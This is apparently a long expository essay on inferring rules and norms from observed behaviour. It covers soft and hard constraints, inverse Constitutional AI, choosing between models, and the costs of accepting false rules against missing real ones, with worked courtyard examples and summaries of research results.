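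Participants thought the norm was less likely after someone broke it, and more likely again if the bystander objected. But the correlations measure how well the models match people's reasoning, not whether people identify norms correctly. Many participants were sure of the norm before they saw anyone act, which made it hard to measure what they learned from compliance. Tan and Ong recommend repeating the experiment with norms that participants don't already know.

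A group of learners can turn a habit into a rule by mistaking it for one. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three simulated learners together with no established norms. Each treated the others' behavior as evidence of shared norms and sometimes obeyed norms that it considered only possible. The learners gradually converged on a shared set of norms without any sanctions, though many of those norms served no purpose. An observer would have been right to infer those norms only after the learners had converged on them.

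### Rules that people sometimes break

A base model that overestimates how much people want to do something leads to false rules. Real rules can also be missed if every rule is treated as unbreakable, because a single careless walker or recording error is then enough to eliminate one.

*Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger, 2025) studies a related problem, in which the observer knows the limits and has to infer the demonstrator's goal. Standard methods need the recorded behavior to respect the limits exactly, but noise in the data can make it appear to violate them. In three simulated systems, replacing the strict limits with penalties gave better results than traditional ways of relaxing them.

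For a soft rule, let e be the share of walks that break it and s the share that the model predicts would do so without the rule. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues derive a likelihood that changes only the total probabilities of complying and of violating, and keeps the relative odds within each group. The rule multiplies the probability of each compliant walk by (1 − e)/(1 − s) and that of each violation by e/s. For N walks with v violations,

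total gain = (N − v) ln[(1 − e)/(1 − s)] + v ln(e/s)

If e and v are both zero, this reduces to the hard-rule gain of −N ln(1 − s). Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also require e to be no larger than s, since people who follow a rule should comply at least as often as people acting at random.

Suppose one of the 20 courtyard walkers crosses the lawn, and the observer assumes a violation rate of 5%. The 19 compliant walks contribute 19 × ln(0.95/0.70), or 5.80 nats, and the violation contributes ln(0.05/0.30), or −1.79 nats. The total gain is 4.01 nats, so the record is about 55 times as probable with the rule as without it. The table compares this with the gate rule, using the same 5% violation rate for the soft rules.

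| Rule | Hard, no violations | Hard, one violation | Soft, no violations | Soft, one violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep off the lawn | 7.13 | Minus infinity | 6.11 | 4.01 |
| Do not use the side gate | 3.08 | Minus infinity | 2.06 | 0.90 |

After one violation, the lawn rule's gain still just exceeds the 3.91 penalty for naming the rule. It would fall short if the observer had assumed a violation rate of 1%, which gives a gain of 3.18, or had chosen 5% after seeing the data and added a penalty for that choice. One person using the gate leaves little evidence for the gate rule. The fountain rule loses all its support if anyone touches the fountain in 20 walks, because that 5% rate is higher than the 3.3% that the model predicts without a rule.

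Some violations are accidents, and an observer who knows the risks can allow for them. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* uses chance constraints, which limit the risk an agent may take of entering a forbidden state. If an icy path gives walkers a 10% chance of sliding onto the lawn, the lawn may still be forbidden, under a rule that tolerates a 10% risk, even after someone slides onto it. The algorithm sets the tolerance as low as the demonstrations allow, so one deliberate step onto the lawn, which carries a 100% risk, would raise the tolerance to 100% and the rule would forbid nothing.

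Soft rules also make it harder to distinguish prohibition from dislike. A rule that reduces lawn crossings from 30% to 5% predicts the same walks as a distaste for wet grass that reduces them equally. An observer who allows for soft rules misses fewer real rules, but can no longer identify a rule by the fact that nobody ever breaks it.

### Learning penalties and counting violations

*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) treats a soft rule as a penalty subtracted from a known reward. Its method, MESC-IRL, adjusts the penalties for 81 grid cells, 8 moves and 3 color labels to make the demonstrations as likely as possible. Any mistake in the known reward can therefore show up as a penalty. In their 2022 paper on the same method, Glazier and colleagues list relaxing the need for a known reward as future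 work.

To compare MESC-IRL with Scobee and Sastry's hard-rule method, the researchers converted each penalty into a score between 0 and 1 and counted scores of at least 0.6 as hard rules. On Scobee and Sastry's own grid, MESC-IRL did better with few demonstrations and about equally well with more. This is a good result for a more general method, but the demonstrators never broke a rule, so the test doesn't show how much soft rules help when people do. The researchers also chose 0.6 because it worked best on this grid. The score isn't a posterior probability, since a penalty of zero gets 0.27 however many demonstrations there are.

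A separate test used soft rules on random grids where 10% of moves went wrong. In the 2021 results, false positives and false negatives both fell with more demonstrations. But each violation lost 50 points and each ordinary move lost 4, so breaking a rule on purpose was worthwhile only if it saved more than 12 moves. Most violations were probably accidents. The researchers didn't run the hard-rule method on these grids, where a comparison would have been most informative.

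*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) describes a simpler approach based on counting. An observer works out which goal an agent is pursuing and lists other plans that would have reached it. Anything that appears in those plans but not in the observed one is a possible prohibition. In the basic method, one violation permanently rules out a prohibition. An extended version counts how often agents avoided each act and how often they performed it, and accepts a prohibition if the ratio exceeds a threshold or if nobody ever performed the act.

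With a threshold of 10, the method keeps the lawn rule after one violation in 20 walks, because the ratio is 19 to 1. The gate rule would have the same ratio after one violation, even though the likelihood gives it much weaker support. The ratio doesn't account for how often people would perform the act if there were no rule. Even if touching the fountain is allowed, the base model predicts a ratio of 29 to 1, so the method would tend to accept a false ban. It would also accept the terrace rule after the original 20 walks, because nobody stepped on the terrace.

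Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that differences in the cost of actions can lead their method to infer prohibitions that don't exist. They left a detailed evaluation for later. In an earlier, unpublished test on a simulated road network, a simpler version of the method found the norms when every driver obeyed them.

### Evidence that can settle a case

Walks by people with different goals can distinguish a prohibition from a shared dislike, even when more of the same walks may not. Suppose ten people are late for a train and the gate would save them five minutes. Even if they all dislike the gate, each might have a 40% chance of using it if allowed. The chance that none of them would use it is then about 0.6%, so seeing all ten avoid it raises the gate rule's probability from 0.1 to about 0.95. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* describes a method that uses this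 variety to look for one constraint shared by experts with several different reward functions. The method works best when some of the goals give people a strong reason to do what they have been avoiding.

Sanctions also help show that an act is forbidden, because a caretaker is unlikely to turn someone back from a gate that is merely inconvenient. But sanctions follow violations, so in a group that obeys its rules, an observer may wait a long time to see a sanction.

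The observer can also ask the caretaker, or change one possible cause and watch what happens. If people start using the gate once someone repairs the latch, they were avoiding the broken latch and no effective ban was stopping them. If they still avoid the gate, a rule becomes more likely, although they may have another reason that the observer hasn't considered. The observer can test the supposed ban on cutting across the corner in the same way, by clearing the mud. The 300 walks that made this ban look certain could not show whether people were obeying a ban or avoiding the mud, because the corner was muddy during every walk.

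## Is there one correct set of rules to find?

If an observer clears the mud and people then cut across the corner, the observer can call the inferred ban false, because the courtyard's owner never made one. Precision and recall both assume a list of real rules like the owner's, but often no such list exists. When people choose between two answers from a chatbot, they record which one they prefer but not why. They may have no fixed principles, or each person may have different ones. An observer can still ask how many principles to infer, but can't answer by counting the real ones.

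### Three aims, three stopping points

An observer may want to recover the rules people follow, predict what they will do next, or describe their behavior briefly. Only the first aim requires a true set of rules. In the courtyard, the same 20 walks lead to a list of rules of a different length for each aim.

Recovery asks for all three real rules, though these walks can't show whether the third is the fountain rule or the terrace rule.

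For prediction, the observer weighs how much a rule would improve the forecast if it is real against how much it would hurt if it is false. Suppose the forecast leaves a 1% chance that a walker breaks each accepted rule. Accepting the gate rule then raises the average log-likelihood of a new walk by about 0.144 if the rule is real and lowers it by about 0.256 if it is false. The rule's posterior probability is 0.71, so it is worth accepting. The fountain rule would raise the average by 0.024 if real and lower it by 0.017 if false, but its posterior is only 0.18, so the forecast is better without it and should use two rules.

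One rule may be enough for a brief description. The lawn rule alone provides 62% of the gain in fit from all four rules together.

| Rules accepted | Real rules missing | Expected change in the forecast from the last rule | Share of the available fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 2 | +0.34 | 62% |
| Lawn, gate | 1 | +0.03 | 88% |
| Lawn, gate, fountain | 0 | −0.01 | 94% |
| All four | 0, but one is false | −0.01 | 100% |

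### Principles behind people's choices

Developers use records of which chatbot answer people prefer to train and rank language models. In a method called Constitutional AI, a model judges answers by a written list of principles, the constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work backward from the choices to a list. They look for the constitution c that maximizes

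agreement(people's choices, a model's choices when it follows c), with at most n principles in c

The user sets n, which takes the place of a stopping criterion. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Show a language model a pair of answers and the person's choice, and ask for principles that would explain it.
2. Group similar principles together.
3. Keep one principle at random from each group.
4. Have the model apply each remaining principle to every pair, voting for one answer or marking the principle as not relevant.
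5. Drop principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, rank the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and keep the top n.

The language model that follows the finished list has preferences of its own, so it acts as the base model. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, OpenAI's GPT-4o already agreed with most of the human choices, and a list of principles didn't improve its predictions. When the researchers reversed every choice, a list learned from 65 pairs raised agreement on new pairs from 27% to 66%. A principle such as "prefer truthful answers" could therefore add nothing to the fit even if everybody follows it, like a ban on something nobody would do anyway.

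Findeis and colleagues don't claim to recover the principles that people used. One inferred principle favors the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". On a set of comparisons from the website Chatbot Arena, it applied to 97% of pairs and matched the choice in 57% of those. The principle is informative as a description, because longer answers did tend to win. But it is hard to believe that people were following it, since few would set out to choose an answer for being too long.

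### Stopping when predictions stop improving

An observer who wants to predict choices can set some observed choices aside, infer principles from the rest, and stop adding principles when accuracy on the held-out choices stops rising. This method doesn't require one correct set of principles to exist, and it penalizes principles that fit only by luck.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested inferred principles on held-out choices from the AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM datasets, using six language models. PRISM covers conversations on social and ethical topics. In their main method, each principle votes on each pair of responses and the majority decides. A greedy algorithm builds the list by repeatedly adding whichever principle gives the highest accuracy on the training choices. It stops only when the list has 30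 principles, so it adds one even if every remaining principle would lower that accuracy.

They compared greedy selection with taking the principles that scored best individually. They also tried refined principles, which they produced by discarding weak candidates early and rewriting mediocre ones. The table shows the accuracy of the majority vote.

| Principles | Selection | Training choices | Held-out choices |
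|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | Greedy | 70.5% | 61.5% |
| Original method | Best individual scores | 66.8% | 62.7% |
| Refined | Greedy | 70.8% | 65.8% |
| Refined | Best individual scores | 69.4% | 65.9% |

With the original method's principles, greedy selection led by 3.7 points on the training choices and trailed by 1.2 on the held-out ones. The held-out figures have margins of error of about 2 points, so the two methods probably predict equally well. The training advantage came from searching for the best fit, the same bias that makes p-values misleading after greedy selection. But greedy selection produced less repetitive lists, because a near-copy of an accepted principle seldom corrects the majority's mistakes. That makes it the better choice for describing the data, even though it doesn't improve predictions.

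With refined principles, extending the list beyond 20 to 30 brought only marginal gains. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy fell beyond that point because weaker principles began to outvote better ones. Clifford and colleagues chose 30 as a reasonable size.

This is useful evidence that a list can be too long even for prediction, but it doesn't give a precise stopping point. Two of the datasets had 400 test comparisons each. At 65% accuracy, that gives a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, much more than one extra principle is likely to add. Comparing two list lengths on the same choices is more precise, but the peak of a flat curve is still hard to locate. An observer who uses held-out choices to pick the length also needs a third set of choices to measure the final accuracy fairly.

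The best number of principles also depends on how they are combined. In another method that Clifford and colleagues tested, only the most accurate principle that applies to a pair determines the result. Adding a weaker principle then affects only the pairs that no better one covers, so many weaker principles can't override a more accurate one.

Held-out data is less helpful for testing hard rules. A false principle about chatbot answers will predict some choices wrongly in almost any new sample, but a false ban on something rare, such as stepping on the terrace, can easily produce no errors.

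### Different lists with the same accuracy

A set of rules is identifiable if no other set predicts the same behavior. Clifford and colleagues found two very different lists of principles whose held-out accuracy is too close to choose between them. On PRISM, principles inferred with DeepSeek V3.1 Chat reproduced 65.7% of held-out choices, and principles inferred with GPT-4o-mini reproduced 66.0%. The DeepSeek list favors answers that show understanding of the user's concern or fully embody a character. The GPT-4o-mini list favors answers that invite the user to say more or give practical advice about cash flow.

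The researchers picked this pair because the accuracies matched, so it shows that such pairs exist, but not how common they are. The match is also less surprising because a language model applied each list and could fill the gaps with its own preferences. With the original method's principles, a language model and a majority vote using the same list agreed on only 73% of held-out choices. Models can also interpret the same principle differently. When two different models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed about 72% of the time on which answer it favored, while repeated runs of one model agreed about 81% of the time.

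Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, tested how well a model can predict people's choices using irrelevant principles. On real choices between more and less harmful answers, three versions of the method each reached about 61% accuracy. A list of unrelated principles, such as preferring cats to dogs, reached 57%, so most of the accuracy didn't depend on finding the right principles.

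They also built a dataset from five known principles and had a language model rate how similar each inferred list was to those five.

| List | Accuracy on 50 test pairs | Similarity to the real principles, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 92% | 5.0 |
| First improved version | 94% | 5.0 |
| Second improved version | 93% | 5.4 |
| Unrelated principles | 62.5% | 2.2 |

The most accurate list was not the most similar one, but this is weak evidence that the two aims conflict. Each pair was judged twice, so one point of accuracy is a single judgment. The similarity scale is also poor, since the real list scored only 5.8 when compared with itself. The experiment does show that it is much easier to use accuracy to rule out a list about cats and dogs than to choose among three plausible lists.

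Noise makes this problem worse. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that noisy data tends to produce many models that fit almost equally well, often including simple ones. This helps an observer who wants a short list of rules that predicts well, but makes it harder to tell which list is true, because a simple model can fit well without describing what produces the behavior.

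### Describing choices with a few rules

*How Many Mechanisms?* (Seror, 2026) examines how concisely a few rules can describe people's choices between lotteries. The candidates are eight simple rules, such as choosing the lottery whose most likely payoff is higher. Seror assigns each choice to one rule that would have recommended it, using the assignment that concentrates the choices on the fewest rules. The index is the sum of the squares of each rule's share of the choices. It equals 1 if one rule accounts for every choice and 0.5 if two rules account for half each.

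Two of the eight rules are "take the left option" and "take the right option", which together can account for any record. Someone who goes left 60% of the time has an index of at least 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52, whatever the reasons for each choice. Only the excess over this minimum is informative. In the main dataset, 686 people made about 517 decisions each. Their average index was 0.545, which is 0.028 above the average minimum of 0.517.

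Adding a candidate rule can never lower the index, so Seror asked how few rules preserve most of the excess. Seror always kept the left and right rules, used half the people to choose the best set of each size from the other six rules, then tested each set on the other half.

| Rules kept, besides left and right | Share of the excess preserved |
|---|---|
| Salience (compare the payoffs that differ most) | 40% |
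| Salience, most likely payoff | 71% |
| Salience, most likely payoff, regret (avoid the largest missed gain) | 82% |
| Salience, most likely payoff, regret, best possible payoff | 90% |

Someone content with 70% would stop at two rules, and someone who wants 90% would stop at four. Neither would be mistaken, because the right length for a summary depends on how much detail its reader wants. Seror explicitly denies that the index shows people use these rules, since it shows only that the rules could account for the choices.

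The amount being summarized is also small, since 90% of 0.028 is about 0.025 on a scale that runs to 1. In an earlier dataset with different lottery problems, the average excess was only 0.006. So how well a few rules describe people depends partly on which choices the experimenters gave them.

### A rule and its consequences

In the chatbot studies, more varied data might eventually separate the competing lists, but sometimes no amount of the same kind of data can distinguish two rules. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proves this for a driver who must not hit a tree. The driver's rule could be "do not hit the tree" or "do not enter any state from which hitting the tree is unavoidable". Obeying either rule means obeying the other, because entering such a state leads to a crash and a driver who never enters one never crashes. The best permitted routes are therefore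 the same under both rules, so safe demonstrations can't distinguish them.

The researchers tested this with about 200 demonstrations by simulated vehicles steering around a circular obstacle. One version could change its speed and direction quickly, and the other had less than half as much control. The obstacle was the same, but the learning method marked a larger area as unsafe for the less agile vehicle. For a very agile vehicle, the unsafe area is nearly the same as the obstacle, which may be why earlier experiments seemed to show that the method recovers the obstacle itself.

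The larger area can make planning easier for the same vehicle, but it is too strict for a more agile one, such as the car with better brakes. An agile vehicle's constraint does transfer to a clumsy one, because the clumsy vehicle can work out its own safety margin around the obstacle.

### Choosing among models that are all wrong

If no candidate is true, an observer may still need a principled way to choose. Whitmeyer (2026), in *How to Pick a Model if You Must*, starts from three conditions:

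- Removing other models should not change the choice between two that remain, provided at least one of them was among those chosen before.
- If exactly one of two models is correct, the observer should choose only that one.
- Extra information that every model predicts equally well should not affect the choice.

With a technical condition that choices stay consistent as the probabilities approach a limit, these single out one method. The observer must choose the models with the highest expected log-likelihood,

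Σ P(z) ln Q(z)

where P(z) is the true probability of outcome z and Q(z) is the model's. This is the same as choosing the smallest KL divergence from the truth. None of the three conditions directly compares two wrong models, yet together they settle every such comparison.

The third condition excludes some alternatives that look reasonable. Suppose two outcomes each happen half the time and a third never happens. Model 1 gives the three outcomes probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and model 2 gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. One measure of overlap multiplies each outcome's true probability by the model's probability, takes the square root, and adds up the results. It favors model 2 by 0.704 to 0.671. Whitmeyer then adds a report that always reads "pass", and for any given outcome both models give "pass" the same probability. The overlap measure now favors model 1 by 0.447 to 0.362, although the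 report gives no reason to change. Log-likelihood favors model 2 both times.

This is a good argument for log-likelihood as a measure of prediction, but it doesn't determine how many rules to accept from a sample. Whitmeyer takes the true probabilities as given, and an observer who knew them would reject the terrace rule. People who obey the real rules step on the terrace in 3.4% of walks, so even a soft ban with a 1% violation rate would lower the expected fit. The observer has difficulty because they have only 20 walks. The result also requires every model to give every outcome a nonzero probability, which excludes hard rules, and it includes no penalty for complexity.

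The best-fitting model can also include a rule that doesn't exist. Nobody cuts across the muddy corner of the courtyard, but if no candidate model includes the mud, they are all wrong. A soft ban with a 1% violation rate is still closer to the truth than the base model's 3%, so log-likelihood favors the false ban even with unlimited data. The ban is the right choice for forecasting walks while the corner stays muddy.

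### The case for a true set

In many settings there is a correct set of rules because somebody made them. A legislature passed the law, an engineer set the robot's speed limit, and the researchers wrote the norms for the simulated village. These rules exist whatever an observer infers, so an inferred rule can be false, and a list that predicts behavior well can still be wrong. Knowing that several lists fit equally well is little help to someone who wants to know whether the terrace is open.

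This is right about those settings, but even when a true set of rules exists, observed behavior may not be enough to identify it. In the garden, the true list closes only the orchard and the pond, but a list that also closes the gravel path predicts exactly the same visits.

People who think there is one true set of rules can answer that new circumstances will distinguish between such lists. If the owner opens the orchard, the base model predicts that about 23% of visitors will take the path, while the list with the false rule predicts that nobody will. Under the base model, the chance that 20 visitors would all avoid the open path is about 0.6%. New circumstances could also help with the tree. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proposes, but does not test, learning a constraint from several vehicles with different handling and keeping only the area that all of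 them avoid, which should approximate the tree itself.

Transfer to new tasks is therefore a better test of recovery than accuracy on more of the same data, but it also depends on assumptions. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies rewards inferred from agents whose constraints are known. It proves that if the reward can take any form, the inferred reward does not reliably carry over to new constraints and even slightly different dynamics. Suitably restricting the possible rewards solves the problem, but the observer has to justify the restriction on other grounds, much as the courtyard's observer has to justify the pool of candidate rules.

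Evidence on whether rules transfer between groups gives little support to a single correct set for people's choices between chatbot answers. Findeis and colleagues inferred separate lists of rules for two groups of PRISM participants born in different regions. One group's lists favored concise answers, the other's often asked for more detail, and neither group's lists worked well for the other group. Each group might still have a true set of its own. But the researchers had only 30 comparisons for one group and 80 for the other, tested each group's lists on the same comparisons that had produced them, and used only comparisons in which the group had preferred or rejected one particular model, a different one for each group. The lists may therefore describe what was distinctive about those two models' answers more than what either group values in general.

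## What false rules and missed rules cost

An observer who can't tell which of several lists of rules is correct may still know which mistake would be worse. A delivery robot that obeys a false ban on crossing the terrace takes a needless detour, while one that doesn't know about a real ban on touching the fountain may damage it. If damaging the fountain would be much worse than taking the detour, the robot should accept rules on weaker evidence.

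### A cutoff based on costs

Let p be the posterior probability that a rule is in force, F the cost of accepting it if it is false, and M the cost of missing it if it is real. Accepting the rule has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and leaving it out has an expected cost of pM. Accepting it is therefore cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

The table applies this cutoff to the courtyard after 20 walks.

| Costs | Cutoff | Rules accepted |
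|---|---|---|
| A false rule costs ten times as much as a missed one | 0.91 | Lawn |
| Both cost the same | 0.50 | Lawn, gate |
| A missed rule costs ten times as much as a false one | 0.09 | All four |

The fountain and terrace rules each have a posterior of 0.18, so both pass once missing a true rule does more than about 4.6 times as much harm as accepting a false one. An observer who accepts both knows that each is probably false, but accepts them to avoid the greater harm of missing a true rule.

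In terms of the total gain in fit, with π as the rule's prior probability, the condition is

total gain > ln[(1 − π) / π] + ln(F / M)

The first term is the evidence threshold set by the prior, and the second adjusts it for how bad each kind of error is. With a prior of 0.1, the first term is 2.20 nats. If missing a rule is ten times as bad as adding a false one, the second term is −2.30, so the threshold falls to −0.11. Every unbroken rule then passes, however weak the evidence for it, and the observer ends up with the same list as an observer who treats all unknown acts as forbidden.

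A fixed cutoff implies a ratio between the loss from a false rule and the loss from a missed one, even if nobody states it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer accepted rules at a posterior of 0.95, which makes sense if a false rule does 19 times as much harm as a missed one. The payoffs in their simulation don't support a single ratio. An apple is worth 1, each action subtracts 0.01 and breaking a prohibition subtracts 1. A detour loses the same amount whether or not the rule is real, while ignoring the rule loses something only if it is real. The break-even probability is therefore the loss from the detour divided by the penalty for a violation. (This is the same formula, with the loss from a missed rule equal to the penalty minus the detour saved.) That probability is 1% for one extra step, if the delay itself doesn't matter, and 100% for giving up an apple.

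This calculation doesn't depend on how often a rule matters. If people would touch the fountain on 3% of walks, the detours and the violations both happen on those walks, so a rule about a rare act should have the same cutoff as a rule about a common one. Scobee and Sastry's threshold, which rejects rules about rare acts, is therefore a poor choice if a single violation is very harmful.

The two errors also differ in how easily a learner can correct them. Someone who breaks a missed rule may be reprimanded and learn from it, but someone who obeys a false rule never finds out what would have happened if they had broken it. This favors a higher cutoff where violations are minor and other people react to them. A robot that can destroy itself with one mistake has no chance to learn from it, which favors a lower cutoff.

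### Errors that compound

Judging each rule separately works only if the total harm from errors equals the sum of the harm each would do alone, and sometimes it doesn't. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's 68 candidate rules include separate bans on moving while facing north, east, south and west. An agent that accepts one of these bans can still turn and then move, but if it accepts all four it can never move.

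Suppose each ban has an independent posterior of 0.2 and the cutoff is 0.09. All four pass, although the chance that all four are real is only 0.0016. Leaving out any one of them would let the agent move, at a 20% risk of breaking a rule. To find this better list, the observer has to compare whole sets. The expected cost of accepting a set A is

Σ P(T) × cost(A, T)

where the sum runs over every set T that might be the real one. Covered probability has diminishing returns, but here the damage has increasing returns, because the fourth false ban does far more harm than the first three. Missed rules can behave in the opposite way. Missing a ban on the northern half of the lawn costs nothing if the observer has accepted a ban on the whole lawn.

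### Measured losses in robots

In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) trained safety filters, programs that change a robot's intended move only when it looks dangerous. Their method infers a constraint from demonstrations, uses it to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, and trains the filter on those labels. They also trained a filter on the true labels, and comparing the two shows how much errors in the inferred labels degrade the filter. A third filter, from the earlier method ROCBF, treats states at the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe.

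The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal, followed by the share that ended in a collision, for three of their four tasks.

| Task | ROCBF | Inferred labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot going around an obstacle | 9.8% / 0% | 80.6% / 0% | 86.2% / 0% |
| Car moving at a constant speed | 6.4% / 69.3% | 97.6% / 1.8% | 99.6% / 0.3% |
| Small drone avoiding the ground | 0% / 75.0% | 77.2% / 17.1% | 98.0% / 1.5% |

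No robot collided with anything in the first task, so it isolates the harm done by false constraints. ROCBF marked part of the experts' route as unsafe, and about 90% of its runs failed to reach the goal in time. Results with the inferred labels were only 5.6 percentage points worse than with the true ones, not much more than the reported spread of 4.4 points.

In the drone task, the main problem was missed danger, and 17.1% of runs ended in a collision instead of 1.5%. Half of this difference came from a shortcut Yang and Sibai used to speed up training. Without it, the collision rate was 9.3%.

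False constraints don't necessarily improve safety. In the car task, ROCBF's car rarely reached the goal and usually crashed. A plausible reason is that the robot in the first task can stop when its filter rejects every move, while the car has to keep going.

Yang and Sibai's method treats a state as unsafe if its score reaches a cutoff, and they found the results highly sensitive to that cutoff. They used cutoffs from 0.3 to 0.6 for different tasks and suggest testing several values to choose one. To compare the test results, someone has to decide how many failed runs are as bad as one collision, which amounts to choosing F and M.

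*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* measured both losses on four harder simulated tasks. The researchers trained each method on 40 human demonstrations per task, with three random seeds. VICRL infers a probability distribution over constraints. SafeQIL, the paper's own method, doesn't infer constraints explicitly but lowers the estimated value of actions in states unlike the demonstrated ones. VICRL builds on the standard learning algorithm PPO and SafeQIL on another, SAC, so the table includes both algorithms without constraints. Each cell gives the reward, then the safety cost.

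| Method | Reach a goal | Circle within boundaries | Press buttons | Push an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 26.7 / 57.2 | 32.6 / 408.7 | 11.7 / 431.8 | 0.7 / 238.6 |
| VICRL | 21.9 / 63.0 | 26.3 / 5.5 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −9.1 / 55.8 |
| SAC, unconstrained | 27.5 / 49.2 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 19.5 / 299.3 | 1.5 / 245.4 |
| SafeQIL | 5.3 / 34.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −0.6 / 57.2 |
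| Human demonstrator | 11.4 / 0 | 24.3 / 0 | 14.1 / 0 | 7.5 / 0 |

In the circling task, where the only constraint is a boundary, VICRL removed almost all the safety cost and still earned slightly more reward than the human. In the button task it also became much safer, but its reward fell far below zero, which the researchers attribute to overly strict constraints. The human earned 14.1 with no violations, so avoiding violations in this task doesn't require giving up that much reward.

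In the goal task, VICRL earned somewhat less reward than PPO and was no safer. A list of constraints can include false rules and miss real ones at the same time. In that case, a different cutoff may not help much, because the learner has the wrong constraints, not just too many or too few.

In the button task, VICRL's safety cost was 35.5 lower than SafeQIL's, but its reward was also 10.3 lower. VICRL is therefore preferable only to someone who would give up at least 0.29 units of reward to avoid one unit of safety cost. This threshold is rough because SafeQIL's safety cost had a standard deviation of 73 across the three seeds.

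### Habits mistaken for norms

False rules can also lead a learner to break real ones. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) put a small language model into a group with two others to answer difficult multiple-choice questions. The other two share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden norm, such as including a particular symbol, and otherwise reply "No response." They also have personal quirks that nobody enforces.

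A second model edited the newcomer's messages to fit the group's norms. It copied quirks along with the norm, and the versions that followed the norm best also copied the most quirks. In one case the norm required a single symbol, but the inferred rule also required a triangle, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish".

The researchers then limited messages to 200 words and gave the other models longer quirks, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Even with the best-performing helper, the newcomer's accuracy and its rate of following the norm both fell by more than half. The researchers' explanation is that copying the quirks left too little room for the answer and the real norm. Part of the fall may come from the word limit, because the experiment introduced it together with the longer quirks. But the fall was especially steep for the versions that had copied the most quirks before,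 which supports the explanation. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on preschool children, who copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside.

### Pointless rules that groups enforce

Some rules look like quirks but are real. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule important if obeying it directly benefits someone else, and silly if it doesn't. People may still care deeply about a silly rule. Awá men in Brazil, for example, use only dark feathers for their arrows, smoke the feathers over a fire and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine hunting trips that ethnographers recorded, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine.

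An observer interested only in what makes an arrow fly would leave out most of these practices. But the one man who makes extra-long arrows with bright feathers is mocked for it, which is good evidence that the others are following rules. The group enforces a silly rule but not a false one, even though both can look equally pointless.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model to explain why such rules might help a group. In each encounter, one member is the potential victim of a violation and another is a bystander, who either always punishes violations or never does. An outsider obeys the rule only if the bystander is a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim neither gains nor loses. Members are better off leaving the group if less than half of it are punishers, but they don't know the actual share.

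Encounters under silly rules let members learn what share of the group are punishers without risking a loss as a victim. Suppose members believe the share is 60%, but after some upheaval that belief carries the weight of only two observations. Meeting one non-punisher lowers the estimate to 1.2/3, or 40%, which is low enough to make leaving look sensible. If nine in ten encounters involve silly rules, a member sees about ten bystanders for every important encounter. If six of those ten are punishers, the estimate stays at 60% and now rests on the equivalent of 12 observations.

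The researchers simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members for each setting. After a shock like this, about 75% of the groups in which nine in ten encounters were silly still existed after 250 time steps, with about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules did worse. When only 40% of members were punishers, staying was a mistake, and groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members.

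These benefits depend on silly rules being only a small burden. Punishers lose a little each time they show that they will punish, and silly rules make them do this more often. When members already knew fairly well how many punishers there were, more silly rules made groups more likely to collapse.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found another benefit, practice, in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). Eight simulated agents gather berries worth 4 points each. One kind is poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent starts getting only 1 point per berry. The delay makes it hard to learn which berry was responsible.

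In one version of the simulation, eating the poisonous berry is taboo, and an agent that eats it changes color in the other agents' view. Punishing an agent marked this way gives the punisher 15 points and takes 35 from the target. Each punishment lowers the group's total by 20 points, but the group still did better with the taboo than without it, because punishment follows the mistake more quickly than the poison does. The group did even better when a harmless berry was also taboo.

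Köster and colleagues explain that an agent has to learn to avoid each berry separately, but learning to punish one violation also helps it punish others. The second taboo gives agents more practice at punishing, and better enforcement makes it easier to learn to avoid the poison.

### What a shorter list loses

Dropping a silly rule from a long list can do harm, even though breaking the rule hurts nobody directly. The learner may be punished, and if many learners drop the rule, the group gets less information about enforcement and less practice at it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether large numbers of self-driving cars that ignored drivers' silly rules would have this effect, but they leave the question open.

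They also recommend that a learner keep the important rules and compromise on the silly ones when obeying every rule is too burdensome. M in the cutoff is usually larger for an important rule, so the learner should accept that rule on weaker evidence.

None of this justifies accepting false rules. If only the learner believes in a ban, nobody else punishes violations, so the learner gets no information about enforcement and no practice at it. Enforcing such a ban can also do harm. In Köster and colleagues' simulation, when an agent punishes an unmarked agent, the punisher loses 20 points and the target loses 35. The group therefore loses 55 points, compared with 20 when the target is marked.

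### False norms that become real

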